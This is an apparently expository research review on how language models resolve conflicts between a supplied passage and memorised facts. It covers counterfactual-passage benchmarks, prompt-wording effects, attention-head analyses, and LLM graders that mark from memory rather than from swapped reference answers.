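Luo and colleagues gave some of FaithEval's false science passages to five 2026 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models followed the passage in most cases for every other source in the study, but not for this one. But the researchers left out the instruction to use only the passage. Without that instruction, rejecting a false claim, such as that wood is magnetic, is not an error, so the result doesn't show whether newer models would still fail FaithEval's own test.

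### How the task changes the error

Sun and colleagues argue that earlier studies disagree partly because nearly all of them used one kind of task, answering questions from a passage. In their own study, they kept the facts the same and varied the task.

They started from two datasets of questions that have more than one acceptable answer, each with a supporting passage. For each model they kept only the questions on which it had a consistent belief, which left 7,250 for GPT-5.2. Every question then came with passages of three kinds:

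- A passage that agrees with the model's belief.
- A plausible contradiction, which is the dataset's own passage for the other answer.
- An implausible contradiction, which GPT-4o wrote by editing the material to break with common sense or logic.

If a model has memorised that a boulder carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a passage could contradict this plausibly by attributing the grooves to Mars's gravity, or implausibly by attributing them to a dance party.

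The five tasks differ in which source the model should use. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. The context-only and memory-only rows show the percentage of correct answers. The other rows show F1 scores, which give partial credit.

| Task | What the model has to do | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Copy the sentence that answers the question | 75.1 | 71.4 | 80.4 |
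| Context-only | Answer from the passage alone | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 |
| Memory-only | Ignore the passage and answer from memory | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
| Combined | Give both the remembered answer and the passage's | 84.4 | 61.5 | 69.0 |
| RAG | Read two conflicting passages and give both answers | 82.3 | 60.2 | 67.1 |

Contradictions had little effect on copying, so the model could find the relevant sentence even when it contradicted the model's memory. They caused problems when the model had to choose an answer itself. A test that only involves copying out a sentence will therefore miss most of the problem.

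GPT-5.2 was the only leading commercial model in the study. On the context-only task, its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage was implausible than when it agreed with the model's memory. On the memory-only task, the model scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 33.7% when the passage was a plausible contradiction, and 71.8% when it was an implausible one.

GPT-5.2 did not fully keep to either source when the instructions required it. It relied too much on its memory in the context-only task and too much on the passage in the memory-only task, so it makes little sense to say that it simply favours one over the other.

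Making a model more likely to follow the passage can help it on one task and hurt it on the other. When the researchers added an explanation to the plausible contradictions, the larger Qwen2.5-14B improved from 70.2% to 85.5% on the context-only task but fell from 25.7% to 4.1% on the memory-only one. Repeating the passage also helped models on the context-only task, and hurt them less on the memory-only one. Since repetition adds no new reasons, the models can't have been responding only to the quality of the argument.

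The memory-only result is easy to overstate, because the plausible passages contradict the model's belief but aren't necessarily false. The original datasets accept both answers. For a question about the most common occupation in the Indian village of Kodimunai, for example, the sources support both fishing and a group of professions such as IT and medicine. A model that switches from one answer to the other has failed to follow the instruction to ignore the passage, but it hasn't necessarily accepted a falsehood. It may also give up a belief about a disputed question more easily than one about the capital of France.

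The context-only result needs more caution, because some of the correct answers in the first column come from memory, and those answers become wrong when the passage contradicts them. Part of the drop may therefore come from the model reading the passage poorly, rather than from it understanding the passage and still preferring its memory.

The size and direction of the effect also vary between models and prompts. Sun and colleagues call GPT-5.2's loss the largest, but their full results show a loss of about 46 points for Qwen2.5-14B. In the main experiment, the small Mistral-7B did much worse on the context-only task when the passage contradicted its memory. In a later test of different instructions, it did better when the passage contradicted its memory, scoring about 58%, compared with 45% when the passage agreed. The memory-only result was more consistent. Mistral did worse with contradictions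 under all three versions of the instructions.

### What the models of 2026 do

Jeripity Venkata tested five more recent models on 450 questions, mostly about who directed, wrote or made something. Each question came with a one-sentence passage that bluntly asserted a wrong answer. One passage named John Farrow as the director of *Breaking Bad*, a television series that began decades after his death. The table shows how often each model gave the passage's wrong answer. The last two columns are from a smaller test on 100 of the questions.

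| Model | Sentence and question only | After the model had given its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | about 100% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | about 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | about 100% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | about 100% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | about 100% | 51% |

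With no instruction about which source to use, four of the five models followed the sentence they were given at least 96% of the time. That overstates how often they abandoned a fact they knew, because without the sentence they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly. But for the third of questions with the most popular subjects, the same four models still followed the sentence 94% to 99% of the time.

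The second column shows that a model is more likely to defend an answer from memory if it first gave that answer in the same conversation. Researchers should therefore measure a model's beliefs in a separate conversation. The earlier answer may not be the only cause, though, because the second prompt also stated that a new source disagreed.

GPT-5.5 always used only the document when told to, while GPT-5.2 lost 31 points on a similar task. When told to use its own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the document only 6% of the time, while GPT-5.2 got two thirds of the questions wrong when the passage was plausible. GPT-5.5 is newer and may be better at following instructions, but the tests differ too much to settle this, because one used a blunt sentence about a film or a book and the other used whole passages about questions on which real sources disagree.

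Question format may also explain why some tests find much more reliance on memory. FaithEval and Sun and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so the remembered answer appeared in the prompt as one of the options, while Jeripity Venkata asked for a free answer. In Kortukov's "Unrelated text" experiment, models were more likely to keep their old answer when it appeared in the prompt. A list of options could have the same effect, in which case multiple-choice tests exaggerate how often a model would override a passage when writing freely. Running the same questions in both formats would test this.

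Luo and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions, but except on FaithEval's passages, their models still chose the document's wrong answer in most cases, even though they had memorised the right one. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their memorised answers most often, while Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved more like the two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

Without instructions about which source to trust, a recent model will usually follow a passage that contradicts its memory, if the passage is at all believable. It is more likely to answer from memory when it has memorised the fact well or the passage's claim is absurd. This is reassuring for ordinary RAG systems but less so for benchmarks, because test writers who invent obviously false passages to separate reading from memory are using the kind that models are most likely to reject.

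### How often is an override silent?

Evaluators can't rely on reading the outputs to find every case where a model overrides a passage, because models don't always say they are doing so. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the minority of responses that mentioned the conflict tended to keep the remembered answer, so a model is more likely to mention the conflict when it overrides the passage than when it follows it.

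Some responses, most often from Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B, pointed out the conflict but still followed the document. This is bad for a user who has supplied a false document by mistake. But in a reading test that tells the model to use only the passage, following it is correct, whether or not the model mentions the conflict. Such a test loses validity when the model answers from memory.

Disclosure of the conflict also varies by model and subject. GPT-5.4 mentioned it far more often than the other four models. The models accepted false claims about psychology most often and flagged them least.

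The answer format also affects whether a model mentions a conflict between the passage and its memory. Luo and colleagues asked for two to four sentences of justification, which left room to mention one. FaithEval requires the exact answer, and many benchmarks accept only a letter or a few words. In those formats, a model that overrides the passage will nearly always do so without saying so, because the answer has no room for an explanation.

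*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. The agents had stored a user's preferences and then received instructions that contradicted them. This is a conflict between two texts, not between a text and what a model learned in training. Across all 1,383 runs, the agent mentioned the conflict in 5.1%, stopped to ask the user in 5.9%, and disclosed nothing in the other 89%. In 876 of the 887 runs where the agent settled the conflict by calling a tool, it wrote no accompanying text.

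Sun's results suggest that models seldom present both sides, even when they have room to explain. In the RAG task, models were told to reflect all of the passages in their answer, including any contradictions, and could choose more than one option. With two plausible passages, Qwen2.5-7B selected exactly the two correct options only 1.3% of the time. Two of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models and Mistral-7B did so even less often. These are small, older models, but GPT-5.2's F1 score on the task was 59.7, about the same as Qwen2.5-7B's. A model that always chose only one of the two correct options would score 67.

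A model that doesn't mention a conflict may still have noticed it. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models two incompatible personas to adopt, another conflict within the prompt. When the researchers asked directly whether the personas were compatible, 96% of responses raised the problem in some form. When the models were doing a task, half of the responses didn't mention the problem, and only 7% stated that the personas were incompatible.

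An evaluator could use the same method with a passage by asking the model, in a separate conversation, whether the passage contradicts any of its memorised facts. A direct question can prompt a model to report a conflict that isn't there, so the evaluator should also ask about some true passages. The replies would help identify the questions where the model might override the passage, but only its answer to the original question can show whether it answered from memory.

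## What decides whether memory or the passage wins?

Studies of context-memory conflict differ in their models, facts and prompts, so it is hard to tell which difference changed the result. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) introduced a simple test about capital cities that lets researchers vary one thing at a time. Each prompt begins with a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London," followed by "Q: What is the capital of Poland?" and an "A:" for the model to continue. London counts as an answer from the prompt and Warsaw as an answer from memory.

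Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the test on 31 models in *Memory vs. Context?*, using 47,299 prompts about 218 countries. They also tested five other kinds of fact. The models range from 124 million to 32 billion parameters and come from four families: OpenAI's old GPT-2, the Pythia research models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Mistral's Ministral-3. The "passage" is a single sentence with no supporting evidence, which makes the conflict easy to control but makes the test very different from an ordinary reading test.

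### Model size, and facts the model never knew

Larger models gave the remembered answer more often. The table shows the average rate across the 31 models and the rank correlation between a model's size and its rate. The correlation would be 1 if every larger model gave the remembered answer more often than every smaller one.

| Kind of fact | Remembered answer | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|
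| Official language | 58% | 0.43 |
| World capital | 30% | 0.48 |
| Athlete's sport | 22% | 0.80 |
| Book author | 18% | 0.81 |
| Company headquarters | 7% | 0.77 |
| Company founder | 7% | 0.81 |
| All | 24% | 0.53 |

As a control, Fouilhé and colleagues asked the models for the same facts without the false statement. The GPT-2 models and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the book authors, so they had no competing answer when they repeated the false author from the prompt.

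By contrast, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters could recall 85% or more of the capitals and official languages, the two kinds of fact with the weakest correlation with model size. Much of the stronger correlation for other kinds of fact is therefore probably because larger models can recall more facts, not because they are more likely to answer from memory when they can recall the fact. Restricting each model's results to the facts it can recall would separate the two effects.

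Small models can also repeat the statement in the prompt without understanding it. When the researchers changed the statement to say that London is *not* the capital of Poland, and likewise for the other countries, the smallest Pythia model still favoured the city in the prompt 97% of the time, compared with 96% for the original statement. For the largest Pythia model, the figure fell from 51% to 9%. A high context-following score for the small model is therefore evidence that it copies from the prompt, but has almost no bearing on whether it understands the prompt.

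### How familiar the fact is

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick counted how often each country and city appeared in Pythia's training text, which is public. The models gave the remembered capital more often for countries that appeared often. They were also less likely to accept a false capital if it was a well-known city, such as Beijing, than if it was an obscure one, such as Palikir in Micronesia.

Most developers do not publish their training data, so Fouilhé and colleagues estimated a model's familiarity with a country from how common the country's name is in general text. As expected, 17 of the 31 models clearly gave the remembered capital more often when the name was more common. The largest Pythia model gave it for 11% of prompts about the tenth of countries with the least common names and 75% of prompts about the tenth with the most common names. But for Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the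 study, the rate was 11% for the least common names and 9% for the most common.

The researchers suggest that Qwen3's much larger training set may have fixed even rare capitals firmly in memory, or that word frequency is a poor guide to what the training set contains. A simpler explanation for Qwen3-14B is that it gave the remembered capital at most 2.4% of the time in any group, which leaves no room for a difference between groups. That can't explain every exception, because the version of Qwen3-14B without post-training gave the remembered capital 21% to 32% of the time and showed no upward trend either.

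Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measured familiarity's effect without needing a conflict. They define the *susceptibility* of a question as

χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) Σ_a p(a | c, q) log [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ],

where q is a question about a particular person or place, c a context and a an answer. The inner sum measures how far one context shifts the model's probabilities for the possible answers, and the outer sum averages this over many contexts. A susceptibility of zero means that no context makes any difference. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, real names had significantly lower susceptibility than invented ones for 73 of 122 kinds of open question. The measure counts any change in the answer, including a change to something the context does not support, so it captures influence and not faithfulness.

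Whether a fact changes over time may matter more than how well known it is. Augenstein describes experiments in which models accepted false contexts about permanent facts more readily than contexts about facts that change or that people dispute. This is a problem for RAG, since changing facts most need updating. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but measured how changeable a fact is by the number of edits to its subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database. Most of the questions were about who made a film or a book, which doesn't change however often people edit the entry.

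### What post-training does

Developers first train a *base model* to predict text. In *post-training*, they train it further to follow instructions, hold a conversation or reason at length. Fouilhé and colleagues compared base models with post-trained models of the same size. The table shows the change in the share of remembered answers, in percentage points.

| Kind of fact | Qwen3 | Ministral-3 Instruct | Ministral-3 Reasoning |
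|---|---|---|---|
| World capital | −10.0 | +41.4 | −13.8 |
| Official language | −31.8 | +10.0 | −18.1 |
| Book author | −11.4 | +38.0 | +4.5 |
| All six kinds | −12.7 | +20.9 | −5.0 |

The results behind these averages vary widely. On book authors, post-training lowered the share by 60 points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but raised it by 7 points in the 14-billion-parameter one.

The researchers gave every model the same raw text, without the chat formatting that post-trained models normally receive, and counted only the first ten tokens (words or pieces of words) of the answer. This keeps the comparison equal, but post-trained models were not built for these conditions, especially reasoning models, which normally write at length before answering. The direction of the effect could differ in ordinary use.

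*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found a more consistent effect. In all three model families tested, instruction-tuned models followed a terse false statement less often than their base models did. When the false claim came in a coherent passage, the difference nearly disappeared, and both versions followed it 88% to 100% of the time. Instruction tuning may therefore make models less likely to follow bare assertions without much changing how often they follow claims presented with evidence.

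Whether post-training pushes a model towards its memory or the passage probably depends on the training examples. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) examined three collections of instruction data and found that few of the examples required the model to use text supplied by the user. Such data does little to train a model to rely on that text. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) instead trained Qwen3 models with relevant documents in the prompt. The models then made better use of supporting documents, but became more vulnerable to misleading ones and less accurate when given none. Chen's group had found much the same when it varied the number of retrieved passages in training. Knowing only that a model has been post-trained is therefore not enough to predict what it will do when its memory and the passage conflict.

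### The wording of the question

The largest effect in the study came from the wording of the question. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement the same and tried five ways of asking for the capital:

- The original question and answer format.
- "The capital of Poland is"
- "Poland's capital is"
- "I learned that the capital of Poland is"
- "Of course, the capital of Poland is"

Qwen3-14B favoured the remembered capital in 0% of prompts with the original format, 71% with the plain unfinished sentence, and 95% with "Of course". Qwen3-32B went from 2% to 95%. The gap between a model's highest and lowest figures was 7 to 16 percentage points for the GPT-2 models, but reached 90 in Pythia and 82 in Ministral-3.

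Some variation between wordings is normal. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models gave at least two different answers to 15% to 30% of ordinary benchmark questions when researchers paraphrased them. A move from 0% to 95% means at least 95% of the prompts changed their result.

Scoring errors can exaggerate the effect of wording. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) points out that rigid scoring rules often fail on answers in an unexpected format. This is unlikely to explain the capitals result, because the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two cities rather than interpreting a written answer.

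A better objection is that the five wordings differ slightly in meaning. People write "of course" before something everyone knows, so it is a fair cue to name Warsaw, while "I learned that" suggests new information. Part of the swing may therefore be a sensible response to the change in meaning. That would still leave the 71-point difference between the question and the plain unfinished sentence unexplained, since neither contains an obvious hint about whether to answer from memory or the passage.

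### The text around the false claim

Fouilhé and colleagues also replaced the bare statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on the same false claim. All 31 models then gave the context's answer more often. The median increase was 19 percentage points, and the base version of Qwen3-8B rose from 39% to 97%. The GPT-2 models changed little because most already gave the bare statement's answer about 90% of the time. The three Ministral-3 Instruct models still gave the context's answer least often, at 71% to 76%.

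Adding evidence also lengthens the prompt, which could itself make models answer from the passage more often. To test this, the researchers put 128 tokens about plant cells between the bare statement and the question. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, this irrelevant text raised the share of in-context answers from 29% to 93%. When the same text came before the statement, the share was only 41%. But in many Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, the irrelevant text lowered the share, by as much as 39 points. Supporting evidence is therefore the more plausible explanation for the increase in the newer families, while for Pythia a longer prompt might be enough.

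Repetition had a strong effect too. Stating the false capital twice instead of once brought every Pythia model to between 85% and 97%.

### What happens inside the model

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, which process text through a stack of layers. For each position in the text, the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers), and every layer adds to it. Some of these additions come from *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier in the text. Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers with 16 heads each, or 384 heads in all. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score, called a *logit*, for each possible next token. The higher the logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to that token.

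Since the final vector is a sum, researchers can estimate how much each head contributed to the choice between two answers. For Poland, the contribution of head h is

d_h = (u_Warsaw − u_London) · o_h,

where o_h is the vector that the head adds, and u_Warsaw and u_London are the vectors that the model uses to calculate the two cities' scores. A positive result means that the head pushes towards Warsaw, and a negative one that it pushes towards London. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick called heads that consistently pushed towards the remembered answer *memory heads* and those that pushed towards the answer in the prompt *in-context heads*.

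They then multiplied the output of one memory head in Pythia-1.4B by −0.7 to reverse its effect. The share of answers from the prompt rose from 26% to 86%, and the share from memory fell from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the same head had much less effect, raising the share from memory only to 50%.

This worked as a switch between memory and context only for capitals. When the researchers made the same changes on CounterFact, a dataset with false statements about many subjects, the model gave fewer answers from memory, fewer from the context, and more that matched neither. The memory head mostly promoted words related to geography, so it seems to have supplied place names rather than controlled the use of memory in general.

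A further problem is that the same head can push towards memory in one prompt and towards the context in another, even when both prompts make the same kind of false claim. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) switched off individual heads in Google's Gemma-2b and picked out the four whose removal most increased the probability of the in-context answer after a one-sentence false claim. When a coherent paragraph made the claim instead, removing two of these heads reduced that probability. In one case, an increase of 0.13 became a decrease of 0.17.

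The effects of separate changes also do not simply add up. With the coherent paragraph, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Changing the most effective component raised this to 0.12 and changing the top three raised it to 0.24, but changing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. A change in an early layer alters the input to later heads, which can affect what they do.

Fouilhé and colleagues used the *logit lens* to examine when the choice appears. This method takes the vector after each layer and converts it into logits as if that layer were the last. The capital with the higher logit is the answer the model favours at that point. In all four families, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. This shows when the preference becomes readable as a word, but earlier layers may already contain the information that settles the choice in a form the logit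 lens doesn't reveal.

An evaluator therefore can't use an attention head identified with one prompt template to establish whether an answer to a different template came from memory or the passage. The evaluator would need to check the head's role on the prompts used in the test.

### The three-regimes proposal

Jeripity Venkata argues that researchers have been comparing three different situations, or "regimes", each with its own main influence:

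| Situation | Main influence |
|---|---|
| The model sees one document, with nothing to bring up its own answer. | How coherent and convincing the document is |
| The model's own answer and a conflicting document are both in the conversation. | How well the model has memorised the fact |
| The instructions tell the model which source to use. | The instructions |

The study's own results fit the scheme fairly well. When the models were shown only a false sentence, the subject's popularity made little difference for four of the five, but it mattered more once they had given their own answer. GPT-5.5 then followed the false sentence for 95% of the least popular subjects and 71% of the most popular. The figures for Llama 4 Maverick were 85% and 54%. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed.

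How the researcher presents the model's earlier answer also matters. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98% of the time when the researcher stated its earlier answer in a single message, but 84% of the time when that answer appeared as the model's own turn in the conversation.

The capitals experiments are a harder test of the scheme. All of their prompts give the model one document, and in that situation the scheme predicts that the document's quality will matter most and the fact's popularity will matter little. A coherent passage increased context-following in every model, which gives the first prediction some support. This evidence is independent, because Jeripity Venkata did not vary the quality of the documents. But the country's popularity had a large effect in many models, and changing the wording of the question had a larger effect than improving the passage.

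One could defend the scheme by treating "Of course" as an instruction to use memory, which would move that prompt into the third situation. The 95-point swing would then resemble the 94-point difference between telling GPT-5.5 to use only the document and telling it to use its own knowledge. But if two words can move a prompt from one situation to another, a researcher may not know which situation applies until after seeing the answers, which makes the scheme less useful for predicting results than for explaining them.

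The two studies also differed in the models they tested and the input they used. The commercial models received ordinary chat messages, and they may be less sensitive to small changes of wording than open models continuing raw text. Running the five wordings on the commercial models would show whether they are. For now, the three situations are a useful checklist of what to hold constant when comparing studies, but not a complete account of what decides the answer.

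### Can developers make a model use the passage?

Researchers have proposed many techniques for making models use a passage more, or ignore it when it is irrelevant. Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared seven of them on 11 models in their benchmark, *CUB*. Some techniques change the prompt or train the model further. Others suppress particular attention heads, or adjust the probabilities of the next word by comparing the model's predictions with and without the passage. One has the model check whether the passage is relevant and whether its own answer is faithful to the passage.

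The benchmark draws on three datasets:

- CounterFact, with single-sentence statements that the researchers generated from a database.
- Natural Questions, with Wikipedia passages in which the researchers replaced the answer to create a conflict.
- DRUID, with real claims and evidence from the internet, where the model has to decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient.

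Prompting, further training and suppressing memory heads each brought models to an almost perfect score on the false statements in CounterFact, but none brought a comparable improvement on the other two datasets. When Hagström and colleagues combined the scores for true and conflicting passages, the best pairing of model and technique scored 100% on CounterFact and about 74% on each of the others.

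The datasets differ in more than realism. The false answers in Natural Questions are also artificial, and a model can fail on DRUID by misjudging evidence it has read carefully. The gap is therefore partly due to DRUID's passages being harder to interpret. It is still a good reason to distrust a technique tested only on one-sentence conflicts, because most real passages are similarly hard to interpret.

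Techniques that made models follow conflicting passages more often also tended to make them follow irrelevant ones. Suppressing memory heads had this effect, while one method that adjusts probabilities had the opposite effect. Averaged over all three kinds of passage, the gains on Natural Questions and DRUID were close to zero. The figures for irrelevant passages in DRUID are weak evidence because the test set contains only about 17 such passages.

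*CUB* also qualifies the finding about model size. On Natural Questions and DRUID, larger models generally made better use of passages, especially when the passages were true. On CounterFact, scores generally fell as models got larger, though the correlation was about zero among the Qwen models alone. Hagström and colleagues suggest that a single sentence is often too little to override what a large model has memorised. Larger models' tendency to answer from memory may therefore be mostly a reaction to unsupported assertions, and the capitals test does not show that they are worse at using real documents.

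### What a context-following score describes

A score from one template depends on both the model and the prompt's wording. Qwen3-14B appears to ignore its memory completely with the original question format, but appears to ignore the prompt with "Of course". Changing the wording can even reverse a ranking of models. The largest GPT-2 model gave the remembered capital in about 31% of prompts in the original format, and no GPT-2 model's figure changed by more than about 16 points between wordings. The largest GPT-2 model therefore relies on memory more than Qwen3-14B in the original format and much less with "Of course".

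An evaluator should therefore ask each question in several ways and report the spread as well as the average. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes three scores for ordinary benchmarks: the average accuracy over all wordings, a strict score for reliable success across them, and a lenient score for success under any of them. The same scores would work for context-following. If a model follows the passage under three of five wordings of a question, that question counts as 0.6 toward the average score, 0 toward the strict score and 1 toward the lenient score. A company that can't control how its users phrase their questions should care most about the strict score.

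The prompt wordings should ask for the same thing. "Answer from the document" and "answer from your own knowledge" call for different behaviour, so an evaluator should report their results separately. Averaging them would make a model that obeys both instructions look unreliable.

Prompts that are being compared should produce answers in the same format, or in formats the scorer handles equally well. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) set out to measure how a model's answers changed as the prompt asked for more or less reliance on the supplied text. The prompts at the two ends of the scale led to answers in different formats, and the scorer was more sensitive to one format than the other. The paper therefore could not determine how much of the difference in scores came from the model's use of the text.

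## Do graders mark from memory instead of the reference answer?

To compare a candidate answer with the reference answer, a grader needs some knowledge of language and names but no knowledge of the subject. For example, it may have to recognise that "Natasha" and "Sasha" can be the same person.

Researchers test whether graders compare the two answers by using false reference answers, for the same reason that they give tested models counterfactual passages.

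### The swapped-reference experiment

Lee and colleagues took 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions, the science dataset SciQ and PopQA, which mostly asks who did something, and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. For each question, they replaced the original reference answer with a false one and had GPT-4o write both answers as full sentences. Thirteen models then graded these candidate answers: three from OpenAI, three of Meta's Llama models and seven of Alibaba's Qwen models.

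One question asks who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup. The original answer is Gianluigi Buffon. The researchers made three kinds of swap:

- A random answer of the same type, taken from another question, such as Joyce John II.
- A random answer of a different type, such as Paris.
- A plausible mistake written by GPT-5. For this question, that could be Jens Lehmann, who kept goal for Germany at the tournament.

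Two reference answers and two candidate answers make four pairings. The table shows the right verdict for each pairing and the verdicts of three hypothetical graders whose memory interferes with their marking.

| Reference | Candidate | Right verdict | Marks only from memory | Requires a match and a true answer | Accepts a match or a true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Buffon | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
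| Buffon | Joyce John II | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Joyce John II | Buffon | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |
| Joyce John II | Joyce John II | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct |

All three faulty graders get the first two rows right, so a test with true references would not reveal their faults. With the swapped reference, the grader that marks only from memory gets both rows wrong, and the other two get one wrong each. An accuracy of 50% with swapped references can therefore come from a grader that is too strict or one that is too lenient.

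Lee and colleagues measured the damage as the gap between two accuracies,

gap = ACC_original − ACC_swapped,

where each accuracy is the share of right verdicts over the two candidates. The table gives both accuracies for four of the graders, using random swaps of the same type.

| Grader | Natural Questions | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.5% → 59.3% | 98.5% → 49.8% | 98.0% → 70.9% | 97.1% → 64.3% |
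| Qwen-3-30B | 98.5% → 69.7% | 98.6% → 49.3% | 99.5% → 86.5% | 98.1% → 69.7% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 98.7% → 91.5% | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.7% → 97.8% | 97.7% → 93.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% → 95.7% | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.7% → 99.3% | 97.6% → 95.1% |

The four graders looked almost equally good when the reference answers were true. When the references were false, GPT-4o was no more accurate on the science questions than a grader that rejects every answer, while GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any dataset.

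### Too strict or too lenient

The two kinds of error affect a tested model in opposite ways, so it matters which pairing a grader gets wrong. These are the shares of right verdicts on Natural Questions, again with random swaps of the same type:

| Grader | True reference, true answer | True reference, false answer | False reference, true answer | False reference, matching false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
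| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 98.5% | 91.7% | 26.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.9% | 98.1% | 88.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.4% | 98.1% | 83.6% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.7% | 97.1% | 92.6% | 98.7% |

GPT-4o made most of its errors when the candidate answer matched a false reference. It passed only about a quarter of these answers, although it just had to compare them with the reference. But it also rejected most true answers that did not match the false reference, so it did take the reference into account. It behaved like the strict grader in the earlier table, which requires an answer to match the reference and to be true.

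The reasoning models made the opposite mistake more often. They nearly always passed answers that matched the false reference, but they sometimes also passed true answers that did not match it. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning version of Qwen-3 did this most. On SciQ, it correctly rejected only 24% of the true answers that contradicted the reference.

Lee and colleagues stress the first kind of error, which was more common in most of the graders without built-in reasoning. Qwen-2.5-72B is an exception. On SciQ it gave the right verdict on 23% of the true answers and 47% of the matching false ones, so its accuracy with swapped references was 35%. A grader can fall that far below 50% only if it often makes both kinds of error, which is the pattern closest to marking from memory alone.

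A simple calculation shows what GPT-4o's errors would do to a test with counterfactual passages. Suppose that a tested model gives the passage's false answer on a share *f* of the questions and the true answer on the rest. The reference is the false answer, so the model's score should be *f*. If GPT-4o passes 26.8% of the matching answers and 8.3% of the true ones, as the Natural Questions results suggest, the score it reports is

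reported score = 0.268f + 0.083(1 − f).

A model that follows the passage 80% of the time would score 23%, and one that follows it 40% of the time would score 16%, so the 40-point difference shrinks to 7 points. With GPT-5's error rates, the same models would score 80% and 44%.

### Is memory the cause?

Lee and colleagues' main evidence that memory causes these errors comes from another swap. They asked each grader the questions directly and, where its answer differed from the original reference, used that answer as the new reference. The accuracy gap on Natural Questions then nearly disappeared for the thirteen graders. The researchers concluded that graders can follow the procedure when the reference matches the answer they would give.

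The comparison is less decisive than it looks. It includes only questions where the original reference contradicts the grader's memory and the swapped one agrees with it. If any contradiction with memory were enough to spoil the grading, accuracy should have been clearly lower with the original references. A gap near zero means the graders did about equally well with both. Their memory of these answers may be weak, or a contradiction may not affect their grading as long as the reference is a sensible answer to the question.

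How much this matters depends on which questions the main experiment included, and the description is hard to follow. The counts indicate that the researchers sampled the questions at random and used the same ones for every grader. However, the description also mentions a filtering step and a separate set of questions for each grader, which could suggest that they kept only facts the grader knew. Only the set for the belief-matching swap varied by grader, with 327 of the Natural Questions items for GPT-4o and 351 for GPT-5.

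If those 327 items are among the 1,000 in the main experiment, as the counts suggest, they provide a rough test of how GPT-4o grades when its own answer naturally differs from the reference. GPT-4o wrongly rejected about 55 of the 1,000 true answers paired with true references. Even if all 55 were among the 327, it accepted the reference in at least 272 of them, or 83%. Some of the disagreements will be only differences of wording, such as "secularism" where the reference has "separationism". If only half were real, the same calculation gives a minimum of about two thirds, compared with about a quarter for the randomly swapped references.

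The evidence from famous names supports the memory explanation better. Lee and colleagues replaced people in the reference answers with either the 50 people in PopQA with the most Wikipedia page views or the 50 with the fewest. In one altered reference, Dwayne Johnson is the actor who played the Elephant Man. Every grader had a larger gap with the famous people than with the obscure ones. A grader that has memorised many facts about Johnson has more reason to reject him than to reject an obscure person. Similarly, in the capitals experiments, models were less likely to accept a false capital if it was a well-known city.

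The gap was also larger for stable facts than for fast-changing ones, as labelled by FreshQA. Lee and colleagues suggest that models hold stable facts more firmly in memory. That is reasonable, but it conflicts with the experiments Augenstein described, in which models accepted false contexts more readily when the facts were permanent. Those models were answering questions, not grading, and a random swap may also look odder for one kind of fact than for the other.

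The most direct evidence comes from the explanations GPT-4o wrote when the researchers asked it to reason before giving a verdict. They read 100 cases in which it had given the right verdict without an explanation and the wrong one with it. In all 100, the explanation appealed to facts that contradicted the reference. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the reference and candidate answers were both the preservation of slavery. GPT-4o objected that the reference did not fit the story and marked the candidate incorrect. Because the researchers selected only cases that had switched to an error, the sample illustrates such errors but cannot establish what share of all errors come from memory.

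### Size and reasoning have different effects

Lee and colleagues conclude that the fault persists as graders become more capable, but their evidence supports this for size and not for reasoning. The table shows the accuracy gap in percentage points for pairs of graders from the same family, with random swaps of the same type.

| Grader | Natural Questions | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
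| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 48.0 | 19.5 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 27.6 | 41.1 | 13.6 | 23.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.7 | 42.3 | 15.0 | 23.3 |
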